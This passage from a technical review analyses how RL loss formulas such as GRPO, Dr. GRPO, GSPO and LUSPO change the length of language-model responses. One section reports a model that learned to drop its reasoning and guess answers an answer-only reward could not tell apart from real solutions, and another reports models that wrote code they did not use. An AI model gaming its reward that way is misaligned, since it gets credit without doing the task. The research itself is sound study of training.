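It is also unclear how much of the shortening the easy problems caused, because Bounhar and colleagues did not run a comparison without them. In the second stage, they filtered out the easier problems and kept the same cap, and answers continued to shorten on average. This suggests that the cap caused at least part of the shortening.

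Their explanation is that a model trained only on harder problems learns to associate reward with length, because those problems need longer solutions. But that is a relationship across problems, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same problem. A hard problem therefore lengthens answers directly only if its right answers are longer than its wrong ones. The explanation works better as a description of spillover, in which easy problems counteract habits the model learns on hard ones.

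The order of the problems may also affect response length. Xiao and colleagues compared three schedules for their training method, which also includes an explicit reward for length. Responses on three benchmarks averaged 175 tokens when training left out easy problems at first and hard ones later, 266 with the opposite order, and 318 when training left out both throughout.

A change in the mix of problems can also alter a length curve even when the policy stays the same. *NGRPO* (2025) describes this in DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every answer is right. The remaining problems were harder, so the answers recorded during training were longer than under plain GRPO, but DAPO's answers steadily shortened in evaluation. Measuring length on a fixed set of prompts avoids this effect of the problem mix.

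### When a guess is enough

On some tasks, a policy can earn the reward without working out the answer. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of 5 to 16 numbers. For example, the longest increasing subsequence of 797, 476, 335, 452, 606 is 335, 452, 606, which has length 3. The model had to report both the subsequence and its length, but an answer-only reward checked just the length. Because the length is a small whole number, a rough estimate is often right.

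Within a few updates, the model dropped its reasoning and gave very short answers. A majority vote over 256 samples gave the right length for about 58% of the test problems, but the right sequence for only about 8%. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the exact sequence instead, the share of problems with the right sequence rose to 42%. The model could therefore learn to do better on the task, but the answer-only reward did little to reinforce this.

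Training does not shorten answers just because their reasoning is unnecessary. If a guess and a worked solution are right equally often, the covariance between reward and length is zero. Something else has to favour short answers. Longer attempts may contain more mistakes or reach the length cap, or the loss may give more weight to short correct answers. Alam and Rastogi did not determine which of these was responsible.

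Response length also collapsed in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), where ordinary GRPO reduced it almost to zero by the end of training. The paper interprets this as the model learning to answer without reasoning. Its own method kept length stable and was more accurate, but it also changed the reward in other ways.

Shorter answers are not always a sign of guessing. *Learning What to Change* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model as an educational agent, using GRPO and a checker that also gave partial credit. Average length per turn fell from 738 to 308 tokens, while the success rate in training rose from 44.5% to 94.5%. Success in a separate evaluation rose from 52% near the start to 80% at the end. These gains would be hard to explain if the model had dropped useful reasoning.

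### Rewards for format

Developers often add a small reward for following a required format, such as placing the reasoning in a marked block before the answer. This ties the reward to length even if the reasoning has no effect on correctness.

In a second run on the subsequence task, Alam and Rastogi gave 90% of the reward for the right subsequence length and 10% for the format. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, but four include reasoning and average 500 tokens, while four omit it and average 50. The longer answers receive 1.0 and the shorter ones 0.9. The standard deviation is 0.05, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. The covariance between advantage and response length is 225, whereas it would be zero without the format reward. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the 0.1 bonus as strong a signal as correctness would be in a group with half its answers right.

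Responses in this run stayed about as long as the original model's, but final accuracy on both lengths and sequences was similar to the answer-only run's. Nearly all responses contained Python code, compared with 35% before training, but the model did not work through the code to get its answer. Alam and Rastogi also tried to predict the models' answers from simple features of each list, such as its longest unbroken rise. These features explained 87% of the variation in answers with the format reward, 74% with the answer-only reward and none for the original model. Correct answers would also be predictable from such features, but the low accuracy on sequences makes heuristics the more plausible explanation. The longer responses therefore seem to have added little.

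The comparison is flawed because the run with the format reward had a cap of 7,680 tokens, while the answer-only run had a cap of 2,048. The higher cap may have helped preserve length. A format reward also protects length only indirectly. Once every answer in a group contains the required block, they all receive the same format reward and it has no further effect, so the block itself can shrink.

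### Predicting the direction

Even with the same problems and reward, the change in response length can depend heavily on the starting model. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on MATH with a reward of 100 for a right answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the correct format and 0 otherwise. Qwen's reasoning grew from 222 to 452 tokens, while Llama's went from 327 to 321. Both became much more accurate. On DeepScaleR, a larger set of mathematics problems, Qwen's reasoning again doubled and Llama's shortened from 355 to 295 tokens. Qwen may have had more to gain from longer reasoning because its reasoning was shorter at the start, but the experiments did not test this.

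Predicting how training will change response length therefore requires knowing how hard the problems are for the model, how it tends to succeed and fail on them, and what the reward includes besides correctness. One practical way to combine these is to sample several answers to each prompt before training, score them with the full reward, including any format term, and calculate the covariance of length and advantage within each prompt. The loss and the length cap can also make responses longer or shorter, separately from this effect.

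This measurement is most useful for the first updates, because the gap changes as the policy changes. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained on MATH with the log-probability reward, reasoning at first became shorter, as the negative correlation implied, but later grew longer again. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tracked the gap throughout training. With GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, wrong answers tended to be much longer than right ones.

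Chance also affects response length. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) repeated GRPO training of a MiniCPM model with five different random seeds for the data. Two of the runs produced models with short answers, averaging 652 and 831 tokens, although training had allowed up to 10,240. A change in length seen in a single run may not recur when the same model is trained again in the same way.

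## How averaging the loss within each response favours short right answers and long wrong ones

GRPO first averages the loss within each response, so each token of response $o_i$ has weight $A_i/|o_i|$. The whole response has the same weight in the covariance rule, because its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If two responses have the same advantage, the shorter one therefore has more influence.

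For example, a group might have two right answers, of 100 and 400 tokens, and two wrong answers of the same lengths. Half the answers are right, so each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

| Answer | Weight of each token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | 0.0100 | 0.250 | 0.275 |
| Right, 400 tokens | 0.0025 | 0.250 | 0.256 |
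| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0100 | 0.250 | 0.225 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.0025 | 0.250 | 0.244 |

The last column is calculated for a policy that can write only these four answers and takes one idealised step of size 10. The step is large because dividing by length makes the weights small. The short right answer gains four times as much probability as the long one, and the short wrong answer loses four times as much as the long one. Right answers become shorter on average (245 tokens instead of 250) and wrong ones longer (256), but the overall mean stays at 250. Without dividing by length, both right answers would gain equally and both wrong answers would lose equally, so neither average would change.

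### Dr. GRPO and the missing divisor

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, described this bias as a possible reason for the growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers. They started from the gradient of the expected reward, in which every token has weight $R-B$, the response's reward minus the baseline, undivided by length. Dividing by the response's length $|o|$ makes the update increase the average of $(R-B)/|o|$ instead, for a fixed $B$. A policy can then shorten its right answers or lengthen its wrong ones to increase that average without getting more answers right.

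The published PPO objective doesn't divide by response length either. But Liu, Chen and colleagues found this division in the code of all five open-source PPO projects they examined (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero), in some cases from before GRPO existed. They suspect that it came from pretraining, where software packs text into fixed-size blocks, so averaging over a block only divides by a constant. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero had reproduced DeepSeek's growing answers with PPO, but because their code also divided by response length, switching from GRPO to PPO had not ruled out this bias as a cause.

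Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right") corrects GRPO with two changes. It divides the summed loss by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of by the response's own length. It also subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining, GRPO raised length and accuracy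 together, and Dr. GRPO again limited the growth in length.

These runs are good evidence that the loss formula can lengthen answers without making the model more accurate. They are weaker evidence about the length divisor in particular, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation. That changes the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in the covariance rule to $p(1-p)$. Other things equal, a question that the policy solves once in 16 attempts then has 23% as much influence on length as one that it solves half the time, down from 48%. If the length gap differs between hard and medium questions, this change alone could alter the average.

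*R²PO* (2026) reports a much smaller effect early in training. On the first 100 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, wrong answers averaged 281 tokens for the base model and 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while right answers stayed at 212. This pattern is consistent with the bias, but it could also come from a change in which problems the model gets wrong. As a model improves, its remaining errors tend to come from harder problems, which usually have longer answers. This is less of a concern in the comparison between GRPO and Dr. GRPO because the two models were about equally accurate.

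Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that Liu, Chen and colleagues looked only at the denominator. They are right that the numerator also grows with length, because a longer response has more terms in its sum. This is why GRPO gives all responses with the same advantage the same total weight, but it does not remove the bias. Fatemi and colleagues prove that when two right answers have the same advantage, the first token of the shorter one generally receives the larger update. That update is about four times as large for a 100-token answer as for an otherwise similar 400-token answer.

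They also prove that lowering the probability of the stop token reduces the loss on a wrong answer, and conclude that a negative advantage is enough to encourage longer responses. But penalising a wrong answer also lowers the probability of its other tokens, which makes stopping earlier more likely, so the result about the stop token does not establish whether length will rise or fall.

Practical advice on the divisor still conflicts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, attributes length bias to averaging over all tokens and recommends averaging within each response first. Dr. GRPO removes that step. The guide argues that a long wrong answer spreads its penalty over many tokens, but this is an effect of averaging within responses, the method it recommends.

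### Does a high success rate shorten answers?

If the divisor shortens right answers and lengthens wrong ones, we might expect a model that is mostly right to write shorter and shorter answers. Liu, Yin and colleagues, who trained one vision-language model with two loss functions, conclude that high accuracy leads to shorter responses and low accuracy to longer ones.

In GRPO, having more right answers in a group does not give the preference for short ones more total weight, because the positive and negative advantages cancel. If seven of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.38, while the wrong one has −2.65, so the seven positive advantages together equal the negative one in size. The same is true whenever a group has both right and wrong answers.

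The covariance rule makes this precise. Since each response has weight $A/L$, the average of length times weight is just the average advantage, which is zero. What remains is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(L,A/L)=\bar L\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\Big(\overline{1/L}_{\text{wrong}}-\overline{1/L}_{\text{right}}\Big),$$

where $\overline{1/L}$ is the average of one divided by the length. The success rate affects the size of the push, but the sign depends only on whether wrong or right answers have the larger average of $1/L$. The method that Han and colleagues use, which adds up the pushes for and against stopping, gives the same sign if we divide each push by the length of its response.

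An average of $1/L$ depends heavily on the shortest answers, so dividing by length can reverse the direction in which training changes mean length. Suppose two right answers have 10 and 400 tokens and two wrong answers have 200 each. The right answers average 205 tokens and the wrong ones 200, and without the division the covariance is +2.5. With the division, the 10-token answer has 40 times the weight of the 400-token one, the covariance is −4.7, and mean length falls.

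Fatemi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from four models on three benchmarks and found that the wrong ones were longer on average in all 12 cases. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, wrong answers averaged 11,519 tokens on MATH-500, compared with 3,518 for right ones. These averages pool easy and hard questions, which can exaggerate the gap on any one question. When wrong answers to the same question are longer than right ones, training shortens answers whether or not the loss is divided by response length, and the success rate determines which loss shortens them more.

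The table shows the covariance for groups of 16 in which right answers have 1,000 tokens and wrong ones 5,000. The last column shows the covariance when each response's summed loss is divided by the mean length of its group, which has the same effect as averaging over all the group's tokens.

| Right answers | Divided by own length | Divided by mean length |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 16 | −0.24 | −0.77 |
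| 1 of 16 | −0.92 | −0.20 |

Averaging the loss within each response shortens answers less on the easy question and more on the hard one, the opposite of what the common claim suggests. On the easy question, the pressure towards shorter answers comes mainly from penalising one very long wrong answer, and dividing by length weakens that penalty. On the hard question, the pressure comes mainly from rewarding one short right answer, and dividing by length strengthens that reward. The easy case may help explain Dr. GRPO's results, since removing the division restores the full penalty on long wrong answers.

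### When rewards and penalties do not cancel

GRPO's advantages average zero in each group, but the weights in other methods may not. Suppose every answer has the same weight $w$ before division by length. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(L,w/L)=w\,\Big(1-\bar L\cdot\overline{1/L}\Big).$$

The product $\bar L\cdot\overline{1/L}$ is above 1 whenever lengths vary. For equal numbers of 100-token and 400-token answers, it is $250\times0.00625$, or about 1.56. Dividing by length therefore shortens answers if all the weights are positive and lengthens them if all are negative, even though the reward does not favour any answer, so in this case the effect depends on the success rate.

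Fatemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about PPO by analysing its loss. Let $R$ be the difference between the actual reward and the value network's last prediction. PPO usually passes this difference back through the response with generalised advantage estimation, which multiplies it by a factor $\lambda$ at each step. A token $k$ places before the end receives $\lambda^kR$, plus corrections for changes in the prediction along the way. Over a long response, these amounts add up to about $R/(1-\lambda)$, which is $20R$ at the usual $\lambda=0.95$. PPO code then divides by the length $T$, so the average loss is roughly

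$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}.$$

For a failed answer with $R=-0.5$, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.005 at 2,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses after failure and shorter ones after success. If $\lambda=1$, every token receives the full $R$ and the average loss is about $-R$ at any length. However, errors in the value network's predictions then accumulate over the response and make training less stable.

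Training only adjusts the probabilities of responses that the policy has already written, so a smaller loss on long failures does not by itself cause the policy to write them. But if each failure has a total weight of about $20R/T$, short failures lose more probability than long ones, so mean length rises. This is only an approximation, since at $\lambda=0.95$ about 95% of that weight falls on the last 60 tokens.

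To test the theory, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer scored −0.5, yet answers grew longer as the loss fell. The growth is better evidence for the theory than the link between length and loss, which is partly arithmetic because the loss contains $1/T$. No answer was right, so training cannot have lengthened answers because longer ones were more often right. The effect should fade once the value network learns to predict −0.5, since $R$ then approaches zero.

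With GRPO, however, the same model's answers quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens when it was trained on four olympiad problems it had not solved. All the advantages were zero, which left only the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short answers incur a smaller penalty. But GRPO also averages the penalty over the tokens of each response, so a short answer does not automatically incur less.

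They then used PPO on eight mathematics problems that the model could sometimes solve. Average length over four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The whole gain came from a set of multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy rose from 40.6% to 53.1%. Accuracy fell by one to three points on the three mathematics benchmarks. The shortening fits the theory, but this model's wrong answers were also much longer than its right ones, which would favour shorter answers even without the divisor.

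### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Discarding either the right answers or the wrong ones is a deliberate way to upset the balance. In the group of four at the start of this section, keeping only the right answers lowers the covariance from zero to −0.28, and keeping only the wrong ones raises it to +0.28.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers became shorter at first and then much longer, while right ones grew slightly. A simpler method, which raised the probability of right answers and lowered that of wrong ones with fixed weights, produced the same pattern. When this method used only right answers, length stayed about the same. Learning from wrong answers therefore seems to have caused the growth, though it also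 improved accuracy, which reached 65.9% with both kinds of answer and 53.6% with right answers alone. Training on wrong answers alone gave 0% accuracy on Countdown, although on GSM8K it did as well as the other methods.

Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth in length to spreading each advantage evenly over a response and dividing by length. But the gradient they give for the simpler method does not divide by length, and that method's wrong answers still got longer. The number of wrong answers also fell during training, so the remaining ones may have been longer because they came from harder puzzles.

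Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, made a similar comparison with and without the divisor. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, computing each advantage from the full group before discarding the right or the wrong answers. They reported accuracy but not length, though the accuracy a model loses under a tight token limit is an indication of how much it relies on long answers. The table shows this loss, in percentage points, when they lowered the limit from 32,768 tokens to 8,192.

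| Training | AIME24, with divisor | AIME24, without | AMC23, with divisor | AMC23, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 3.75 | 3.70 | 2.41 | 2.56 |
| Wrong answers only | 5.26 | 4.90 | 4.76 | 4.24 |

The model trained on wrong answers lost more, as expected from the bias. But removing the divisor closed only about a fifth of the difference on AIME24 and less than a third on AMC23. The covariance rule cannot explain the rest, because without the divisor, rewarding only right answers and penalising only wrong ones push mean length in the same direction. Both raise the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones. The remaining difference may come from parameters that responses share, or from chance variation between runs.

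### GSPO and the loss of wrong answers

Clipping can upset the balance by accident. Liu, Yin and colleagues use this to explain why answers became shorter under group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO). Alibaba's Qwen team developed GSPO to stabilise training, particularly of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*).

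Training software often splits a batch of responses into several parts and updates the policy after each one. By the later updates, the policy differs from the one that wrote the responses. GRPO compares the two policies token by token, whereas GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}.$$

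GSPO then maximises the average of $s_iA_i$, subject to clipping. This objective contains no average over tokens, but the exponent brings the length divisor back into the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta(s_iA_i)=s_iA_i\,\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}).$$

GSPO clips whole responses. A right answer stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio rises above an upper bound, and a wrong one once its ratio falls below a lower bound (*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, 2026). With bounds of 0.9997 and 1.0004, Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO clipped roughly 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, but still learned more from the same amount of compute.

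Liu, Yin and colleagues used bounds of 0.998 and 1.0025. With these bounds, a 500-token right answer counts until its probability has grown to about 3.5 times its original value, and a wrong one of the same length counts until its probability has fallen to about 37% of its original value. The right answer can move about 25% further on a logarithmic scale, so GSPO tends to drop wrong answers sooner. This leaves a surplus of positive weight, which becomes a preference for short answers when the loss is divided by length. In the group of four, dropping both wrong answers has the same effect as training only on the right ones.

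This explanation is plausible, but Liu, Yin and colleagues did not test it by training with equal bounds. In the Countdown experiment, training only on right answers left length roughly unchanged, so a surplus of positive weight does not always shorten answers. Clipping also depends on length. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) found that GSPO clipped short responses more often than long ones when training Qwen3-8B-Base. A ratio averaged over fewer tokens fluctuates more, so it crosses a bound more easily. Clipping short right answers would slow the shortening, but clipping short wrong ones would speed it up, so the net effect is unclear.

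The GSPO loss shortened answers when Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a vision-language model on ViRL39K, a dataset of questions that mostly involve charts, diagrams and science. They call the drop in length a collapse, but the model's average score on six visual reasoning benchmarks rose from 39.2% before training to 43.6%, close to GRPO's 44.0%. Adding DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of harder mathematics problems, made answers longer instead, so the training data can outweigh any effect the loss has on length.

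### Multiplying by length

Liu, Yin and colleagues propose a correction called length-unbiased sequence policy optimisation (LUSPO). It multiplies each response's term in the GSPO objective by $|o_i|$, which cancels the divisor in the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\big(|o_i|\,s_iA_i\big)=s_iA_i\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}).$$

Each token now has weight $s_iA_i$, regardless of response length. Clipping can still remove more wrong answers than right ones, but the surplus of positive weight no longer favours short answers over equally good long ones.

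Two text models were each trained with both methods on DAPO-MATH-17K, with a cap of 32,768 tokens. LUSPO's answers were about one and a half times as long as the other method's, and more accurate.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, GSPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, LUSPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, GSPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens in validation | 2,611 | 3,940 | 6,757 | 11,014 |
| AIME24 accuracy | 11.8% | 14.7% | 76.7% | 83.6% |
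| AIME25 accuracy | 11.2% | 13.9% | 59.2% | 76.3% |

Both methods used the same reward, which gave 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for the required format, and deducted up to 0.3 from answers close to the length cap. LUSPO's answers were longer even though this reward discouraged the longest ones.

Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that longer responses help the model solve harder problems by giving it more room to explore. But length and accuracy rose together, and LUSPO also changes how much the model learns from each response, so these results do not show that the extra length caused the gains. A run that used LUSPO's weights while holding length at GSPO's level would help separate the effect of length from the effect of the weights.

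The vision-language runs give some reason to doubt that length was the main cause of LUSPO's advantage. GSPO averaged 43.6% both when trained on ViRL39K alone, where its answers got shorter, and when trained on the combined data, where they got longer. LUSPO averaged 45.6% and 45.9%, so it led by about two points in both cases. However, the training data differed, and the harder problems may have affected accuracy in other ways.

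## Other ways to weight tokens, and why none is neutral in every sense

Most alternatives to GRPO's per-response averaging also multiply each response's summed loss by a factor, and differ only in the factor. DAPO averages over all tokens, and Dr. GRPO divides by a constant. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a factor meant to reduce noise, and *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) averages right and wrong answers separately.

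The table shows these factors for a group of $G$ responses. Response $i$ has length $L_i$, the mean length is $\bar L$, and right and wrong answers have mean lengths $\bar L_+$ and $\bar L_-$. $M$ is a constant, such as the generation cap. The last column compares the total weight of the tokens in right and wrong answers, ignoring the sign, for a group with two right answers of 500 tokens each and two wrong answers of 1,500 tokens each.

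| Rule | Factor on response $i$ | Right : wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response averaging (GRPO) | $1/(GL_i)$ | 1 : 1 |
| Token averaging (DAPO) | $1/(G\bar L)$ | 1 : 3 |
| Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | $1/(GM)$ | 1 : 3 |
| VL Norm | $L_i^{-\alpha}\big/\big(M\sum_jL_j^{-\alpha}\big)$ | 1 : 1 if $\alpha=1$ |
| Balanced Aggregation | $1/(G\bar L_+)$ if right, $1/(G\bar L_-)$ if wrong | 1 : 1 |

### Token averaging and the true gradient

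Token averaging adds up the loss over every token in the group and divides by the number of tokens. To see how length enters, let $k$ of the $G$ answers be right. Each right answer then has advantage $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. The right answers contain $k\bar L_+$ tokens, so their advantages add up to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,\bar L_+$ over all those tokens. The wrong answers give $-\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,\bar L_-$ in the same way. Write $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ for the average token terms on each side, before multiplication by the advantage. The objective is then

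$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G\bar L}\Big(\bar L_+\,\bar\delta_+-\bar L_-\,\bar\delta_-\Big).$$

Huang and colleagues derive this result and call it a sign-length coupling bias. In the example, the group has 4,000 tokens, each with a weight of 1/4,000 or −1/4,000. The right answers have a total weight of 0.25 and the wrong ones −0.75. Under per-response averaging, the totals would be 0.5 and −0.5.

However, the gradient of the expected reward is also a sum over tokens, each weighted by $R-b$, the reward minus a baseline, so a response with three times as many tokens contributes three times as many terms. The extra terms add noise, but they do not skew the average update away from higher reward. If the choice of a token has no effect on the chance of success, training raises its probability after successes and lowers it after failures, and these changes cancel on average. The "bias" of token averaging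 is therefore an imbalance between right and wrong answers, not an error in the gradient.

Token averaging weights prompts differently from the true gradient. If the average runs over one group at a time, prompts with long answers get smaller updates than prompts with short ones. Dividing by a constant avoids this problem, and averaging over a large batch almost eliminates it.

The bias of per-response averaging towards short correct answers is a practical problem for some tasks. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model that picks out objects in crowded images, where a shorter answer means fewer objects. Early in training, shorter answers more often had positive advantages, and dividing by length amplified the push towards them. A constant divisor removes this amplification, but if shorter answers do score better at that stage, the covariance rule implies that they will still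 gain probability.

### Balanced Aggregation and length-weighted baselines

Balanced Aggregation averages over all tokens in the right answers, does the same for the wrong answers, and weights the two averages by the number of responses in each set. This gives the right and wrong answers the same total weight without favouring the shortest answers in either set. In the previous section's example with right answers of 10 and 400 tokens, GRPO's division reversed a slight push towards longer answers. Token averaging and Balanced Aggregation both keep that push, with a covariance of about +0.012, compared with −4.7 under GRPO.

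Huang and colleagues compared the three rules within the DAPO algorithm, using two models and two sets of mathematics problems. The table shows average percentage accuracy over six benchmarks, at its peak and at the end of training.

| Training | Per-response averaging | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
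| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

Balanced Aggregation had the best final accuracy in three of the four settings, but the best peak accuracy in only two. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Polaris, its peak was 1.2 points below that of token averaging. Its main advantage was stability. After the peak, its accuracy fell by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 for per-response averaging and 3.7 for token averaging. Many of the differences are under a point and could easily be due to chance variation between runs.

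With right-or-wrong rewards, changing the weight of all right answers relative to all wrong ones is the same as changing the baseline and the step size, which helps explain the stability of Balanced Aggregation. In the example with 500 and 1,500 tokens, the method gives each token in a right answer three times the weight of one in a wrong answer. An undivided loss with a baseline of 0.25 does the same, since its weights are 0.75 and −0.25. This baseline is the average reward with each answer counted in proportion to its length, because 1,000 of the group's 4,000 tokens belong to right answers. The match is exact for any mix of right and wrong answers. With success rate $p$ and mean lengths $\bar L_+$ for right answers and $\bar L_-$ for wrong ones, both methods give the weight ratio $(1-p)\bar L_-/(p\bar L_+)$.

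*On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) proposes this length-weighted baseline to reduce noise. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) shows that the least noisy baseline that depends only on the prompt is an average of rewards, with each response weighted by the squared size of its gradient. If that squared size grows in proportion to length, this is the same as weighting by length. In the example, moving the baseline from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the expected squared size of the update by a quarter. The average update stays the same, so the whole reduction is in the noise. According to Schwab, Cognition uses a length-weighted baseline for the same purpose in its SWE-2 model.

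On any one prompt, then, Balanced Aggregation and token averaging push the policy in the same direction on average, if the group is large enough for its averages to be reliable. They differ in noise and in the size of each prompt's step. The steadier training probably comes from these differences rather than from correcting a wrong direction.

Huang and colleagues also found that the recorded loss stayed near zero under the other two rules but drifted far above zero under token averaging, which they interpret as evidence of the coupling. At the first update after sampling, every token ratio is 1 and the loss under token averaging is exactly $-\mathrm{Cov}(L,A)/\bar L$, or 0.5 in the example. A high loss therefore reflects wrong answers being longer than right ones. The fall in accuracy after the peak is better evidence of instability.

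### Giving noisy long answers less weight

He, Luo and colleagues reduce noise by changing the weights of individual responses. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer one mathematics question 128 times, and measured how far each answer's gradient lay from the average of all 128. The squared distance grew roughly in proportion to length. They then treated the gradients as independent measurements of one quantity, some more precise than others. If response $i$ has variance $VL_i$ and weight $x_i$, the combined variance is

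$$V\sum_i L_ix_i^2,$$

which is smallest, for a fixed sum of weights, when $x_i$ is proportional to $1/L_i$. A 500-token answer then gets a weight of 0.75 and a 1,500-token answer 0.25. Replacing $L_i$ with $L_i^\alpha$ makes the rule milder. With $\alpha=0.75$ the weights are about 0.70 and 0.30, and with $\alpha=0$ they are equal, as under a constant divisor. He, Luo and colleagues first published the method as ΔL Normalization and later renamed it VL Norm.

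They describe VL Norm as unbiased because its weights always add up to the same constant. That argument assumes that each response's gradient equals the true gradient on average, whatever the response's length. But length is part of what the policy chose to write, and it is often related to the reward. Let $w=1/L$, let $J$ be the success rate, and let $S$ be the gradient of the response's log-probability. Schwab shows that

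$$\mathbb{E}[w(R-J)S]=\mathbb{E}[w]\,\nabla J+\nabla\,\mathrm{Cov}(w,R).$$

The first term points along the true gradient, while the second pushes the policy to make short answers right more often than long ones. The argument for VL Norm leaves out the second term.

With $\alpha=1$, VL Norm's weights within a group have the same proportions as GRPO's. It therefore has the same bias toward short right answers and long wrong ones, and the same relative noise. Its updates differ only in size, which does not shrink as answers get longer. By the formulas of He, Luo and colleagues, token averaging has higher relative noise than either, by a factor of $\sqrt{\bar L\cdot\overline{1/L}}$, or about 1.15 in the example.

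They trained Qwen2.5 models with each rule, using the same formula for the advantages throughout. The table shows the best checkpoint's accuracy as a percentage. The cap was 3,072 tokens except where stated.

| | Countdown, 3B | Countdown, 3B, cap of 8,192 | Countdown, 7B | Mathematics, 3B | Mathematics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response averaging | 81.1 | 87.4 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 57.3 |
| Token averaging | 80.0 | 84.1 | 80.4 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
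| Constant divisor | 78.1 | 81.9 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| VL Norm, $\alpha=1$ | 84.7 | 89.8 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 59.0 |

On the Countdown puzzles, the two less noisy rules did better in every setting. Answers to these puzzles often reached the length cap, and He, Luo and colleagues suggest that these long responses dominated the update under the other rules. The mathematics results were closer, and $\alpha=0.75$ did slightly better than $\alpha=1$ for both models (51.7% and 59.2%).

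The comparison with GRPO is harder to interpret. VL Norm did better in three settings and slightly worse in two. Within a group, the two rules differ only in step size. Token averaging and a constant divisor also differ only in step size, and their results were up to 2.2 points apart, so step size, chance or both can produce gaps nearly as large as VL Norm's lead. Running GRPO with several learning rates would help show whether VL Norm has an advantage beyond these effects.

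### Comparing segments of equal length

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no choice of divisor can solve the problem. In their view, dividing by length favours short answers through larger updates per token, while not dividing favours long ones through larger totals. Their method, EqLen, changes how the model generates its answers:

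1. The model writes two answers to a prompt in parallel until one of them stops, say after 300 tokens.
2. The finished answer and the first 300 tokens of the other form a pair of equal length.
3. The unfinished text becomes the start of two new continuations, and the process repeats.

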